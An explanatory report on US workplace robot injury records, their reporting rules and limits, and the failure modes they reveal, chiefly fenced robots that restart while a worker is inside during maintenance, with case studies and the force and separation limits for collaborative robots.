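# What workplace robot injury records reveal about failure modes of autonomous machines

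## What counts as a robot accident, and who records it?

Workplace robot injury records are the accounts that employers, manufacturers and government agencies write when a robot hurts someone. Industrial robots have worked in factories since 1961, when General Motors put the first one on a production line in New Jersey. Driverless vehicles and surgical robots came decades later, and their accidents are recorded separately under different laws. The United States has no single register that covers all three kinds of robot.

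People study these files to find failure modes, which are recurring ways in which a machine, or a machine and the people around it, comes to cause harm. An example is a robot arm that restarts while someone is leaning into its workspace. The files include only the events that someone was required to report, and only the facts that the form had room for, so a pattern in them may come from the reporting rules rather than the machines.

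### One jam and its paperwork

On November 1, 2016, a worker at the Libman Company, which makes brooms and mops in Arcola, Illinois, entered a robot's workspace to clear a jam. The robot powered up and pinned the worker against the machine, cutting the worker's liver and causing other internal injuries. The federal record, *The Libman Company*, contains little more about how the accident happened.

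Manufacturers with more than ten employees must record such an injury in their own injury log. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, also collects injury reports. Its rule, *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, gives an employer 24 hours to report a worker's admission to hospital. The employer must supply the firm's name, the place, the time, the type of event, the number of people hurt, their names, a contact person and a brief description. The rule doesn't require the employer to name the kind of machine, so a later reader learns that a robot was there only if someone mentioned it in the description.

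That description is the narrative, a short free-text account of what happened. Most of what we know about robot injuries comes from narratives. OSHA also assigns standard codes to each case. In the Libman case, the event code is "caught in running equipment or machinery during maintenance, cleaning", and the code for the source of injury is "special process machinery", not elsewhere classified. Neither code contains the word "robot", so someone counting robot injuries by code would miss this case.

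Small changes to the story would have sent it somewhere else, or nowhere:

- If the hospital had admitted the worker only for observation, or more than 24 hours after the accident, the employer would not have had to report it to OSHA.
- If the plant had stood in neighboring Indiana, which runs its own safety program for private employers, the case would be missing from OSHA's public file.
- If the worker had died within 30 days, the employer would have had eight hours to report the death, and the case would have gone into a different file.
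- If the worker had jumped clear, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and no federal workplace rule would have required a report.

After receiving a report, OSHA either asks the employer to investigate or sends an inspector. The Libman record has an inspection number, so OSHA evidently inspected. Inspections can lead to a fuller account in OSHA's *Investigation Summaries*, which go back to 1984 and generally describe an accident's causes and the events leading up to it. Staff tag the summaries with keywords, including "Robot".

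A keyword search is a rough way to find robot accidents. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "Robot" include twenty summaries of events between January 2019 and February 2024, nine of them deaths. Most of the headlines describe accidents such as a worker being crushed by a spot-welding robot. But one of the nine workers died of natural causes, another worker lost a finger while taking a tire off a rim, and a third was burned when a wrench touched an energized part. A robot may have played a part in each of these that the headline omits. A narrow definition of a robot accident requires the robot's own powered movement to cause the harm, while a broad one includes anyone hurt while working on or near a robot, such as an electrician burned at its control cabinet. People using different definitions can therefore get different totals from the same file without making a mistake.

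In an older case, from 1987, a worker at a sugar company entered the floor area of a palletizer, a machine that stacks bags on pallets, to clear a jam. According to OSHA's *Employee injured when palletizer actuates unexpectedly*, the worker shifted a misaligned bag that had apparently been blocking a safety light beam, and the machine started up and crushed him. A palletizer of that age was probably fixed machinery and not a robot in the strict sense, so many counts would exclude it. Yet this narrative identifies the failure mode far better than the Libman one does, because it explains that clearing the jam unblocked the beam and the machine started as a result. The Libman wording, "became energized", could describe the same thing, a colleague pressing start, or a fault in the controller.

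The Libman accident would normally have produced one more record, a workers' compensation claim for the medical bills and lost wages.

### How much each machine decides

An industrial robot is a programmable arm or gantry, usually fixed in place and fenced off, that repeats set movements. OSHA's technical manual lists its parts as a manipulator (the arm itself), a controller, a handheld "teach pendant" for programming, and a tool, such as a gripper, at the end of the arm. Conveyors, worktables and other machines usually surround it. Such a robot has little autonomy. A technician sets its path in advance, and sensor signals, such as those showing that a part is in place, a gate is closed or a beam is clear, mostly determine only when the next cycle begins. Some arms also use cameras to correct their aim.

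Collaborative robots are arms designed to share a workspace with people. They limit their force, or they slow down and stop when someone comes near. Most still follow a program, with the slowing and stopping added. Mobile robots, such as automated guided vehicles and driverless forklifts, travel through a workplace. The simplest follow a marked track and stop at obstacles, while newer ones plan their own route around them.

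The meanings of these labels vary. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the government's research body for workplace hazards, uses "collaborative" for any robot that interacts directly with people. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* therefore includes mobile robots and wearable powered exoskeletons in that group. A figure for "collaborative robot injuries" could cover shared-workspace arms alone or a much wider set of machines.

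A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle whose automated driving system does all the driving, with or without a safety driver aboard. It is the most autonomous of these machines, because its software chooses its speed, its lane and when to yield in unscripted traffic. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and US regulators treat Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. Level 3 requires a human who is ready to take over on request, while Level 4 does not, within the limited conditions it is designed for. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and brake together, but the human must stay fully engaged. A Level 2 car is therefore not driverless, though its crashes are reported to the same regulator.

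Most surgical robots have little autonomy. A surgeon at a console moves hand controls, and the instruments inside the patient copy the motion on a smaller scale. The software filters out tremor and enforces limits, but the surgeon chooses each cut. A few orthopedic systems, however, mill bone along a plan the surgeon approved beforehand. "Robot" in an operating-room record therefore usually means a remotely controlled tool, and the word alone is not evidence that a machine acted on its own.

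Learned robots, whose movements come wholly or largely from a model trained on data rather than from written instructions, can have any of these bodies.

### Five American sources

Most of the records researchers use come from five US sources. Two belong to the workplace safety system, and one each to insurance, road safety and medicine.

| Source | Who must report | What triggers a report | How soon | What it contains | Who can read it |
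|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe Injury Reports (OSHA) | Employers under federal OSHA | Admission to hospital for treatment, amputation or loss of an eye, within 24 hours of a work accident | 24 hours | Employer, place, date, narrative, injury and source codes | Anyone, about six months later, without workers' names |
| Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | No duty on employers; federal and state staff compile it | Death from an injury at work | Yearly publication | Worker's job and demographics, event and source codes, narrative | Anyone for summary tables; approved researchers for case files |
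| Workers' compensation claims | Worker notifies employer; employer or insurer files | Work injury or illness needing treatment or time off; thresholds vary by state | Days to weeks, by state | Diagnosis, costs, days lost, short cause description | Mainly insurers and state agencies; researchers by agreement |
| Standing General Order (NHTSA) | Companies that NHTSA names | Qualifying crash on a public road with automation in use within the previous 30 seconds | Five days, or the 15th of the next month for lesser crashes | Vehicle, road conditions, damage, injury, narrative | Anyone, minus confidential and personal details |
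| MAUDE (Food and Drug Administration) | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals; others may volunteer | Death or serious injury the device may have caused; for manufacturers and importers, some malfunctions too | Usually 30 days for manufacturers and importers, 10 working days for hospitals | Device, type of event, narrative | Anyone, minus confidential and personal details |

The Severe Injury Reports are a public file of serious accidents in factories and other workplaces. Deaths are in a separate file. OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses* counts 9,034 reports for that year, from a system that covers roughly half of US workers. Manufacturing accounted for 1,348 of the 2,426 amputations.

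The Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries is the fullest source on deaths. Government staff assemble each case from death certificates, compensation files, OSHA reports, news stories and similar documents, so the census depends much less on any one employer's honesty. However, the research files needed to identify robot deaths are closed to the public. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched them by keyword and found 41 deaths in 26 years.

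Workers' compensation is the insurance system that pays for injuries at work, and each state runs its own version. Claims include much milder injuries than OSHA's reports do, such as sprains and cuts that didn't require a hospital stay. They also record the injury's cost and how long the worker was away. No national file of claims exists, and a claims handler has little reason to note what a robot was doing at the time, since the insurer generally pays regardless of fault.

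Driverless vehicles come under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, which first ordered companies to report crashes in 2021. NHTSA issued the current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), on April 24, 2025. It took effect that June and has two tracks.

A company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployed, or any vehicle involved struck a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian or cyclist. This rule covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 assistance. For automated driving systems only, a crash also qualifies if a vehicle was towed away. Companies must also report less serious crashes with property damage each month, again only for automated driving systems. Damage above $1,000 always qualifies.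 Below that, a crash qualifies if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck something. A company must therefore report a crash in which its driverless car taps a parked van, but usually not one in which another driver taps its car at a red light and causes a few hundred dollars of damage.

Two definitions broaden the order. A vehicle can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, if its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. And a company has notice of a crash as soon as it hears an allegation, even from a news report, whether or not it has checked the facts. But companies may ask to keep confidential the three fields that are probably most useful for identifying failure modes: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative.

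The 2025 amendment loosened the earlier rules, which had required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day, to report Level 2 tow-aways, and to file every month even with nothing to report. In 2026 NHTSA asked for a three-year extension of its authority to collect the reports. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* put the number of companies under the order at 106 and the expected volume at 9,574 reports a year, including updates. Most of the 14 public comments supported the extension but proposed changes, and NHTSA left the order unchanged. No later amendment had appeared by early December 2026.

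MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) is the Food and Drug Administration's database of reports that a medical device malfunctioned or may have contributed to an injury or death. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury, so MAUDE is the only one of the five that routinely collects near misses. Hospitals must report only deaths and serious injuries, and surgeons and patients may report voluntarily. A report does not establish that the device caused the event.

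These reporting systems barely overlap. If a driverless car crashes on a city street and puts its safety driver in hospital, the report goes to NHTSA. The employer does not have to tell OSHA, whose rule exempts most accidents on public roads. If a driverless forklift breaks a warehouse worker's leg, the injury is a matter for OSHA and the insurer, not NHTSA.

Other countries also collect reports of workplace injuries and medical device incidents separately, but their thresholds differ. British employers report deaths, listed serious injuries and absences of more than seven days under regulations known as RIDDOR. The European Union's statistics on accidents at work use a threshold of more than three days' absence and draw on national sources, such as Germany's statutory accident insurers. Japanese employers report to the local labor standards office, and South Korean employers to the labor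 ministry, when an injury keeps someone off work for a few days. For medical devices, EU manufacturers report serious incidents to national authorities, and Japan's device regulator, the PMDA, collects similar reports. Because one country requires a report after a week's absence and another after a night in hospital, the sum of their totals would have no clear meaning.

### Why a count is not a rate

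A count is the number of events in a file, and a rate is the count divided by exposure, meaning the hours, miles or procedures over which harm could have occurred.

In an invented example, two warehouses use mobile robots. In one year, Northside reports six injuries over 600,000 robot-hours, and Southside reports two over 50,000. Southside's injury rate is four times as high, at four per 100,000 robot-hours compared with Northside's one, even though Northside reports three times as many injuries.

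The ranking can flip again if we count the hours people spend near the robots. Suppose those hours were 60,000 at Northside and 40,000 at Southside. Northside then has ten injuries per 100,000 hours and Southside five. Both calculations are correct. The earlier one measures how often a running robot hurts someone, while this one measures the risk to a person standing near a robot, which a worker would presumably care about more. Neither rate is very reliable, though, because the injury counts are so small. One more injury at Southside would raise its rate by half.

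In 2024, OSHA counted 750 severe outcomes in retail and 148 in utilities. Utilities had about a fifth as many cases as retail but more than four times the rate, at 25.3 per 100,000 full-time workers compared with 5.5.

The official overall rate of 6.7 per 100,000 counts 9,755 outcomes rather than 9,034 reports, so a worker who lost a finger and also spent the night in hospital counts twice. The rate also implies a denominator of about 146 million full-time workers, roughly the whole US workforce, but the reports come from only about half of it. Among workers whose employers report to federal OSHA, the true rate is probably closer to twice the 6.7 figure.

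For crashes there is no official rate at all. The companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that its counts are not adjusted for either. The page adds a second problem. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data after a crash may learn of nearly every one, while a manufacturer that relies on customers to call in will miss some, and so the better-equipped company can look worse. In effect, the number of reports is a product of three things:

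reports = rate of harm × exposure × share of harmful events that someone reports

Crash reports can rise for several reasons. If a fleet doubles its mileage and drives as well as before, it will produce twice as many crash reports, other things equal.

The same arithmetic applies to failure modes. Suppose half the narratives in a collection of robot injuries describe a worker clearing a jam, as at Libman. If workers spend one percent of their time near robots clearing jams, the injury rate for that task is 50 times the average, but if they spend half their time on it, the rate is only average. None of the five sources records how many hours workers spend clearing jams.

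## How do industrial robots injure and kill workers?

Researchers have counted robot injuries using the US census of workplace deaths, OSHA's severe injury reports, and workers' compensation claims in Ohio. Most of the deaths happened when a fixed robot struck someone, often while they were repairing it or clearing a fault. The severe injuries were mainly lost fingers and broken bones, and the Ohio claims were mostly for cuts, bruises and strains.

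### Deaths, severe injuries and claims

Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, found the 41 deaths by searching the census narratives for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then reading each match to confirm that a robot played a part. The definition was fairly broad and would include someone who fell while repairing a robot or was knocked into another machine by a robot arm. But 34 of the 41 deaths (83%) involved stationary robots, and in 32 (78%) the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. Maintenance comes up in 24 narratives (58.5%). Seventeen of those specify the job, and 12 of them involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting, which are mostly small jobs that interrupt a shift.

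The 58.5% is a minimum, because a short narrative may leave out what the worker was doing. Maintenance appears in the narratives for 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 (73%) after that. The later share is probably closer to the truth, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics let its staff write much longer narratives from 2011. The official event codes are less reliable than either figure, since only 11 of the 41 deaths are coded as someone being caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning.

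Deaths hardly changed over the 26 years, with seven to nine in each period of five or six years. Annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If American factories followed the same trend, deaths per robot fell. Ohio and Michigan each had six deaths, which Layne attributes largely to their car industries.

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and injured 66 people, whose injuries were mostly lost fingers and broken bones in the head or torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots. OSHA received about 9,000 severe injury reports in 2024, so if the earlier years were similar, roughly one report in a thousand is identifiable as a robot accident. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and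 collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, presumably because a system designed to detect a whole person can miss a hand.

The third file is much larger, and its injuries are much milder. Ohio's state insurer covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched its claims for a long list of keywords, including misspellings. Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 matches and found that 1,076 involved a robot. About 85% of these were "medical-only", meaning the worker missed seven days or fewer. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 57.9% and overexertion for 20.6%. The reviewers classed three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative", a loose category that included ordinary welding and material handling.

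| | Layne | Sanders and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Census of workplace deaths, whole US | OSHA severe injury reports, about half of US workers | State insurance claims, about two-thirds of Ohio workers |
| Years | 1992–2017 | 2015–2022 | 2001–2020 |
| Cases | 41 deaths | 77 accidents | 1,076 claims |
| Cases per year | 1.6 | 10 | 54 |
| Stationary robots | 83% | 70% | 87% |
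| Typical harm | Robot strikes or crushes a worker | Finger amputations, fractures | Open wounds, bruises, sprains |

The same full-speed swing of a robot arm across its cell may kill a worker if it hits the head or chest, take off a finger if it hits a hand, or leave a bruise if it catches a shoulder at the edge of its reach. Hands can reach a pinch point from outside the cell, for example while loading parts, but the arm can usually hit a head or chest only if the worker is inside. People mostly go inside when something needs fixing, which probably explains why maintenance is so prominent among the deaths.

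Reporting thresholds widen the gap between the OSHA reports and the Ohio claims. Employers must report every work-related amputation to OSHA, so amputations are common in the severe injury file, but fewer than five of the 1,076 Ohio claims have a diagnosis of amputation. How often industrial robots appear to cut off fingers therefore depends on which records are used.

The claims also include many injuries in which the robot didn't move. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power. The overexertion cases include workers who strained their backs lifting robot components or loading parts. In another 165 claims, the worker struck an object or piece of equipment rather than being struck by it.

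The median Ohio claim cost $532, but the mean was $7,718 because six workers with permanent total disabilities accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total. Falls, slips and trips made up a tenth of the claims but almost 30% of the cost. Five falls in construction cost nearly $1.3 million. An insurer might reasonably worry more about falls near robots than about robots hitting people.

The figures in the table can't be used to calculate a ratio of minor injuries to deaths. The Ohio file includes one claim for death benefits in 20 years, although Layne counted six robot deaths in the state over 26 years. Very large employers in Ohio tend to insure themselves, and their claims are not in the state file. Most of the deaths in Layne's data happened at employers with more than 100 workers, so some of the missing deaths may well have been at self-insured plants.

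Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. In manufacturing they fell from 68 a year to 23. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards and better robots contributed, which is plausible. If Ohio's factories were adding robots then, as seems likely, claims per robot fell even further. But the researchers lacked reliable employee numbers and couldn't calculate rates, and 2020 was a pandemic year in which many factories closed for weeks. Comparing robot claims with all other claims in Ohio would help test the explanation. If both fell at the same pace, something other than robot standards was probably responsible.

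### The earliest cases

The first known robot death in the United States happened at an automotive plant in 1979. A parts-retrieval arm struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes. Layne's three-sentence account relies on a summary from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) called a 1984 death the first publicly documented robot fatality in the country. They worked for NIOSH, so the government's specialists apparently either hadn't heard of the 1979 death or knew of no public account of it.

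Sanderson and colleagues also collected published findings from other countries. In a 1977 Japanese survey of 18 robot accidents with injuries, unauthorized entry into the robot's working area was an important factor. Swedish researchers studied 36 injuries, of which 15 happened during repair, programming or setup and 14 during normal operation. That split is much more even than in the American deaths.

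The Swedes also calculated an accident rate, which is rare in this field. In 1977 Sweden had one accident for every 40 robots. One American car company counted 16 non-fatal robot accidents in about 24 years. At the Swedish rate, 640 robots would have produced that many in one year, and forecasters thought the company might have over 21,000 robots by 1990. It seems more likely that the company counted fewer kinds of accident than that its plants were much safer than Swedish ones.

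Four Japanese deaths from the same era read much like later American ones:

- A repairman climbed over a safety fence while the robot was operating, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. This was probably Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker whose death in 1981 features in Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026).
- A worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, and the robot crushed him.
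- A worker standing between a robot and a planing machine switched the robot back on before he was fully out of the way.
- A worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach.

Later research in South Korea also examined non-routine work, which means clearing jams, cleaning, adjusting, repairing, testing or programming rather than normal production. Suresh and colleagues list a 2021 study by Kim, Lee and Kang that looked at such work in crushing deaths involving all kinds of machinery across Korean manufacturing.

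### From a stopped line to a moving arm

The standard protection for non-routine work on a machine is lockout. Before the work begins, the worker shuts the machine down, switches off its energy supply, locks the switch with a padlock that only they have the key to, and releases any stored pressure. They then press the start button to check that the machine stays off.

An interlocked gate does less. Opening the gate makes the controller halt the robot, but power usually stays available, and once the gate closes someone can restart the robot from the control panel. In the typical fatal sequence, a worker treats a stopped robot as if it were a locked-out one:

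1. A jam, a misplaced part or a sensor fault stops the robot.
2. A worker goes in to fix the problem without locking out the power. The robot is still, but its program is only waiting for a signal.
3. The signal arrives, because the worker has cleared the sensor or because someone outside has pressed reset.
4. The robot carries on with its program and moves through the space where the worker is.

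Nobody seems to have counted how many deaths follow all four steps. Layne's figures support parts of the sequence, since most of the deaths involved a robot moving under its own power and at least 24 involved maintenance. The individual investigations show how the steps connect.

The best-documented recent case is the death of Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at Ajin USA, an auto-parts maker in Cusseta, Alabama. On June 18, 2016, the assembly line stopped. According to OSHA, Elsea and three co-workers entered a robotic cell to clear a sensor fault, and a robot inside restarted abruptly and crushed her. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* adds that no one in the cell had locked out the machinery. Neither account gives the cause of the restart. Clearing the fault may have restarted the robot, as in the 1987 palletizer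 case, where a worker moved a bag that was blocking a light beam.

In other cases, someone else clearly restarted the robot. On December 2, 2024, an 18-year-old went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the interlock sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. A co-worker who didn't know anyone was inside then reset it from the control panel, and the 18-year-old died, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a safety consultant's account. A padlock on the power switch would have prevented the reset from restarting the robot.

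The person who restarts a robot may not be near it. OSHA's *Employee killed when burned by robotic hot metal pourer* describes a 1996 accident at a foundry. A robot pouring molten aluminum stopped while two visitors from a gas supplier stood beside it with the head of maintenance. The head of maintenance left them, a colleague fixed a switch elsewhere, and the robot started pouring again with the visitors still within its reach.

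Workers sometimes activate the robot themselves. OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot*, from 1994, describes a worker in a wheel factory who was adjusting equipment while holding the robot's controls. He apparently activated the robot while bending over a wheel to check the settings. The robot came in to collect the wheel and pinned him against it. Robots can also move without anyone activating them. MIFACE, Michigan's program for investigating workplace deaths, examined a case from January 2001 in which a gantry robot struck a 29-year-old man on the head and killed him. The molding machine had cycled automatically while he was on top of the robot looking for tools.

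Lockout can't cover every job, because some faults only show up when the robot is moving. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 case in which a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor and asked the operator to restart the cell so he could check the repair. He watched three robots run through two full cycles. During the third, he stepped into one robot's area, and the arm came down on his head. OSHA's rule allows such tests only if the employer makes sure everyone is clear before the power comes back.

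In the 1984 death, the robot was already running when its operator entered its working area at about 1 p.m. on July 21, according to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*. The robot took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and put them in a trimming press, a cycle of 27 steps that took about a minute. Co-workers thought the operator had gone in to clean scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The rear of the robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole", which the company had installed to stop the arm if it ever moved erratically.

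The robot stalled against the operator's body but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Co-workers couldn't free him with the robot's handheld control, but the director of manufacturing eventually freed him with one from another robot. The operator died in hospital five days later.

In most of these cases the robot trapped the worker against something solid, such as a pole, a wheel or a grinding machine. Sanderson and colleagues noticed the same pattern in the 1984 death and all four Japanese deaths. A worker hit in open space may suffer only the blow, but a steel post behind them stops them from moving away. These robots also couldn't detect people. The 1984 robot kept pushing because it was still following its programmed path. At least one American manufacturer had already developed a system that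 reversed the arm when it hit something unexpected.

None of these accounts describes a robot departing from its program, so the failure mode is a machine resuming automatically while a person believes it will stay still. Some of the vaguer accounts, such as the Libman one, could still involve controller faults.

### Who broke the rule?

In the 1984 case, NIOSH concluded that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim". The operator had 15 years' experience and had finished a week-long course on the robot only three weeks earlier, which taught him not to enter while it was running. Co-workers had seen him enter while it was running before and had warned him. Sanderson and colleagues noted that the Japanese victims were also experienced, had gone in to fix something themselves and had got past existing safety measures. They recommended strictly enforcing the rules and taking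 corrective action against anyone who entered without powering down the robot.

Most of the evidence against that conclusion comes from the same investigation. The rail around the robot had a 32-inch gap at one end and a 19-inch gap at the other, so anyone could walk in without opening the interlocked gate. The pole that trapped the operator was a safety device, and neither he nor the managers had recognized that someone could be caught against it. The company was also running six-day weeks, and occasionally seven. After the death, the company put up a fence that closed the gaps.

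By December 1984 NIOSH was advising employers to design robot cells with barriers to keep people from getting between a robot and a freestanding post, and with diagnostic instruments that would let workers do as much troubleshooting as possible from outside the robot's reach. Workers in several of the later cases, including Elsea, entered the cell because of a sensor. If they could have diagnosed or cleaned it from outside, they might not have needed to go in, and whether they followed the lockout rule might not have mattered.

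The evidence that Ajin's management tolerated rule-breaking is unusually good. In the 15 minutes before the robot struck Elsea, workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of their supervisors, who did nothing. Supervisors themselves entered without lockout on two other occasions. The company had written lockout procedures and knew that supervisors had failed to enforce them effectively for at least two years. Elsea, a temporary worker, had been there for only about three months, according to Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker's death* (2023), and it's hard to see how she would have learned that she was supposed to follow the written procedures.

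Ajin pleaded guilty to a willful violation and paid a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, plus $1 million in restitution. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023), an OSHA official blamed the employer for taking "shortcuts to minimize downtime and maintain production".

Those 15 minutes are a problem for the "worker broke the rule" explanation. An investigator who examines only fatal accidents will find a missed lockout almost every time, but would find the same thing if everyone in the plant skipped lockout every day and was rarely hurt. To show that the victim's behavior was the main cause, the investigator would need evidence that other people doing the same job did lock out. The 1984 case offers a hint of this, because co-workers had warned the operator, but the evidence at Ajin suggests that others skipped lockout too.

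A judge considered a similar argument in *Secretary of Labor v. Donghee Alabama, LLC*, a case before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. In January 2019, a production manager at a gas-tank factory stepped inside the cage of an automatic molding machine to watch it run, and a moving part broke his foot. Donghee gave him a written warning after concluding that he had violated its lockout policy, which required him to put the machine in manual mode and run it with a handheld control. However, he had filled in the company's form for unusual work beforehand, listing only "communication" as his protection against the hazard, and the safety manager had signed it. The judge upheld OSHA's citation against the company.

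About three years before the inspection, a maintenance manager at the same plant had disabled the laser scanner that stopped another machine when someone came too close, because false alarms kept interrupting production. His successor knew and left it off. These machines were automated but were not robot arms. Managers would have the same reason to disable an oversensitive scanner on a robot cell.

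Production pressure also featured in a July 2024 accident at an appliance factory, where a supervisor died while trying to service a molding machine. Inspectors from the U.S. Department of Labor (2025) found that the company had allowed workers to bypass the machine's safety doors.

We can't tell from these cases how common such pressure is. All three come from Alabama, and we know the details of two only because the government took legal action. OSHA can fine employers but not workers, so its investigators have good reason to look for what the employer did wrong. A company investigating its own accident has the opposite incentive. OSHA and the company may therefore blame different people for the same death, and a researcher's count of causes will depend partly on whose reports were used.

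The same problem occurs with other machines. In *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing*, Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues studied deaths from 1984 to 1997 that involved lockout failures. Typical victims were cleaning a mixer or a conveyor. Robots add a further danger because their next movement is hard to guess by looking at them. In 1984, NIOSH wanted trainers to teach this warning: "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped."

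Both sides agree that lockout would have prevented most of these deaths, but they disagree about why people skip it. Where investigators looked at what other workers were doing, the evidence better supports production pressure as the explanation. Retraining would have done little at Ajin while supervisors were walking into the cells themselves. Employers who accept the production-pressure explanation would still enforce lockout, but would also move sensors to where workers can reach them safely and put the reset button where the person pressing it can see the whole cell.

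## Do collaborative and mobile robots fail differently?

Most collaborative and mobile robots work without a fence, so a worker can be within their reach without opening a gate or breaking a rule. Mobile robots can fail in ways that a fixed arm can't, such as when a second vehicle drives into someone repairing the first. But the best-documented death involving a mobile robot closely resembles the restart accidents of fenced robots. There is much less evidence about collaborative robots, and nobody seems to have published an injury count that separates them from ordinary robot arms. The Ohio figure that appears to do so measures something else.

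### Limiting the force of contact

Engineers protect people near an unfenced robot by limiting how hard it can hit or squeeze them, or by making it stop before it reaches them.

The force limits come from research on pain. In *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*, Umbreit (2019), who works for the accident insurer of Germany's wood and metal industries, describes a project in which researchers pressed an instrument against 100 volunteers until pressure turned into pain. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the German insurers' research institute first published such limits as a national recommendation. They later went into ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization that covers 29 regions of the body.

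The limits depend on whether the person can move away. In "transient" contact, the robot arm knocks a hand or shoulder, which can recoil. The limit is lower for "quasi-static" contact, in which the robot arm clamps a body part against something solid. The 1984 accident in which a robot pinned an operator against a steel pole is an extreme example of clamping.

An engineer checks a robot by driving it into a measuring device with a force sensor, a spring about as stiff as the relevant part of the body, a layer of rubber in place of soft tissue, and a film that records pressure. Umbreit recommends repeating the measurements every year and after any change to the program or software, because wear and updates can alter the forces.

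A force limit gives almost no protection against a sharp tool, because pressure is force divided by area. If an arm pushes a flat pad of four square centimeters against someone with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram bag, the push may be only uncomfortable. The same force applied through a screwdriver tip of one square millimeter produces 400 times the pressure.

The German Aerospace Center tested a lightweight KUKA arm with tools including a screwdriver, a knife and a needle on materials such as lamb tissue and artificial skin. With collision detection switched off, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*. Engineers can round off or pad a gripper's edges, but a screwdriver has to be narrow to work. They would have to cover its tip whenever it is away from the screw, or keep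 people at a distance.

A robot arm that stops at its force limit can still trap someone, for example by holding their hand against the table. Umbreit lists being stuck after a safety stop as a separate hazard and tells employers to ask for a button that releases the arm's joints.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

The other method is speed and separation monitoring. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field around the robot. The robot runs at full speed when both fields are empty, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops if they reach the protective field.

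The protective field has to be big enough for the robot to stop before the person gets there. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066 for the minimum distance, Sp:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

In this invented example, an arm moves toward a worker at 1 meter per second while the worker walks toward it at 1.6 meters per second, the specification's default walking speed. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows at a constant rate and stops in 0.3 seconds. The table also shows what happens if the sensor is 0.2 seconds late, or if the arm moves twice as fast with the same brakes.

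| Term | What it covers | Sensor on time | Sensor 0.2 s late | Arm twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 0.64 m | 0.96 m | 1.12 m |
| Sr | Distance the arm travels before it starts braking | 0.10 m | 0.30 m | 0.20 m |
| Ss | Distance the arm travels while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| C | How far a hand can get past the sensor's edge before detection | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
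| Zd + Zr | Errors in locating the person and the robot | 0.06 m | 0.06 m | 0.06 m |
| Sp | Minimum distance | 1.15 m | 1.67 m | 2.18 m |

Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimeters to the required distance. Suppose the engineer sets the field at 1.15 meters and the sensor later develops the 0.2-second delay. The arm would still be moving at almost half a meter per second when it met the worker, even if the worker's hand hadn't got past the sensor and the position measurements were perfect. The fault would be visible only in the timing, so an investigator might find that the robot had followed its program, the scanner had detected the worker and the stop had worked.

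Speed matters even more than delay. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) uses a version of the formula in which braking distance grows with the square of the arm's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

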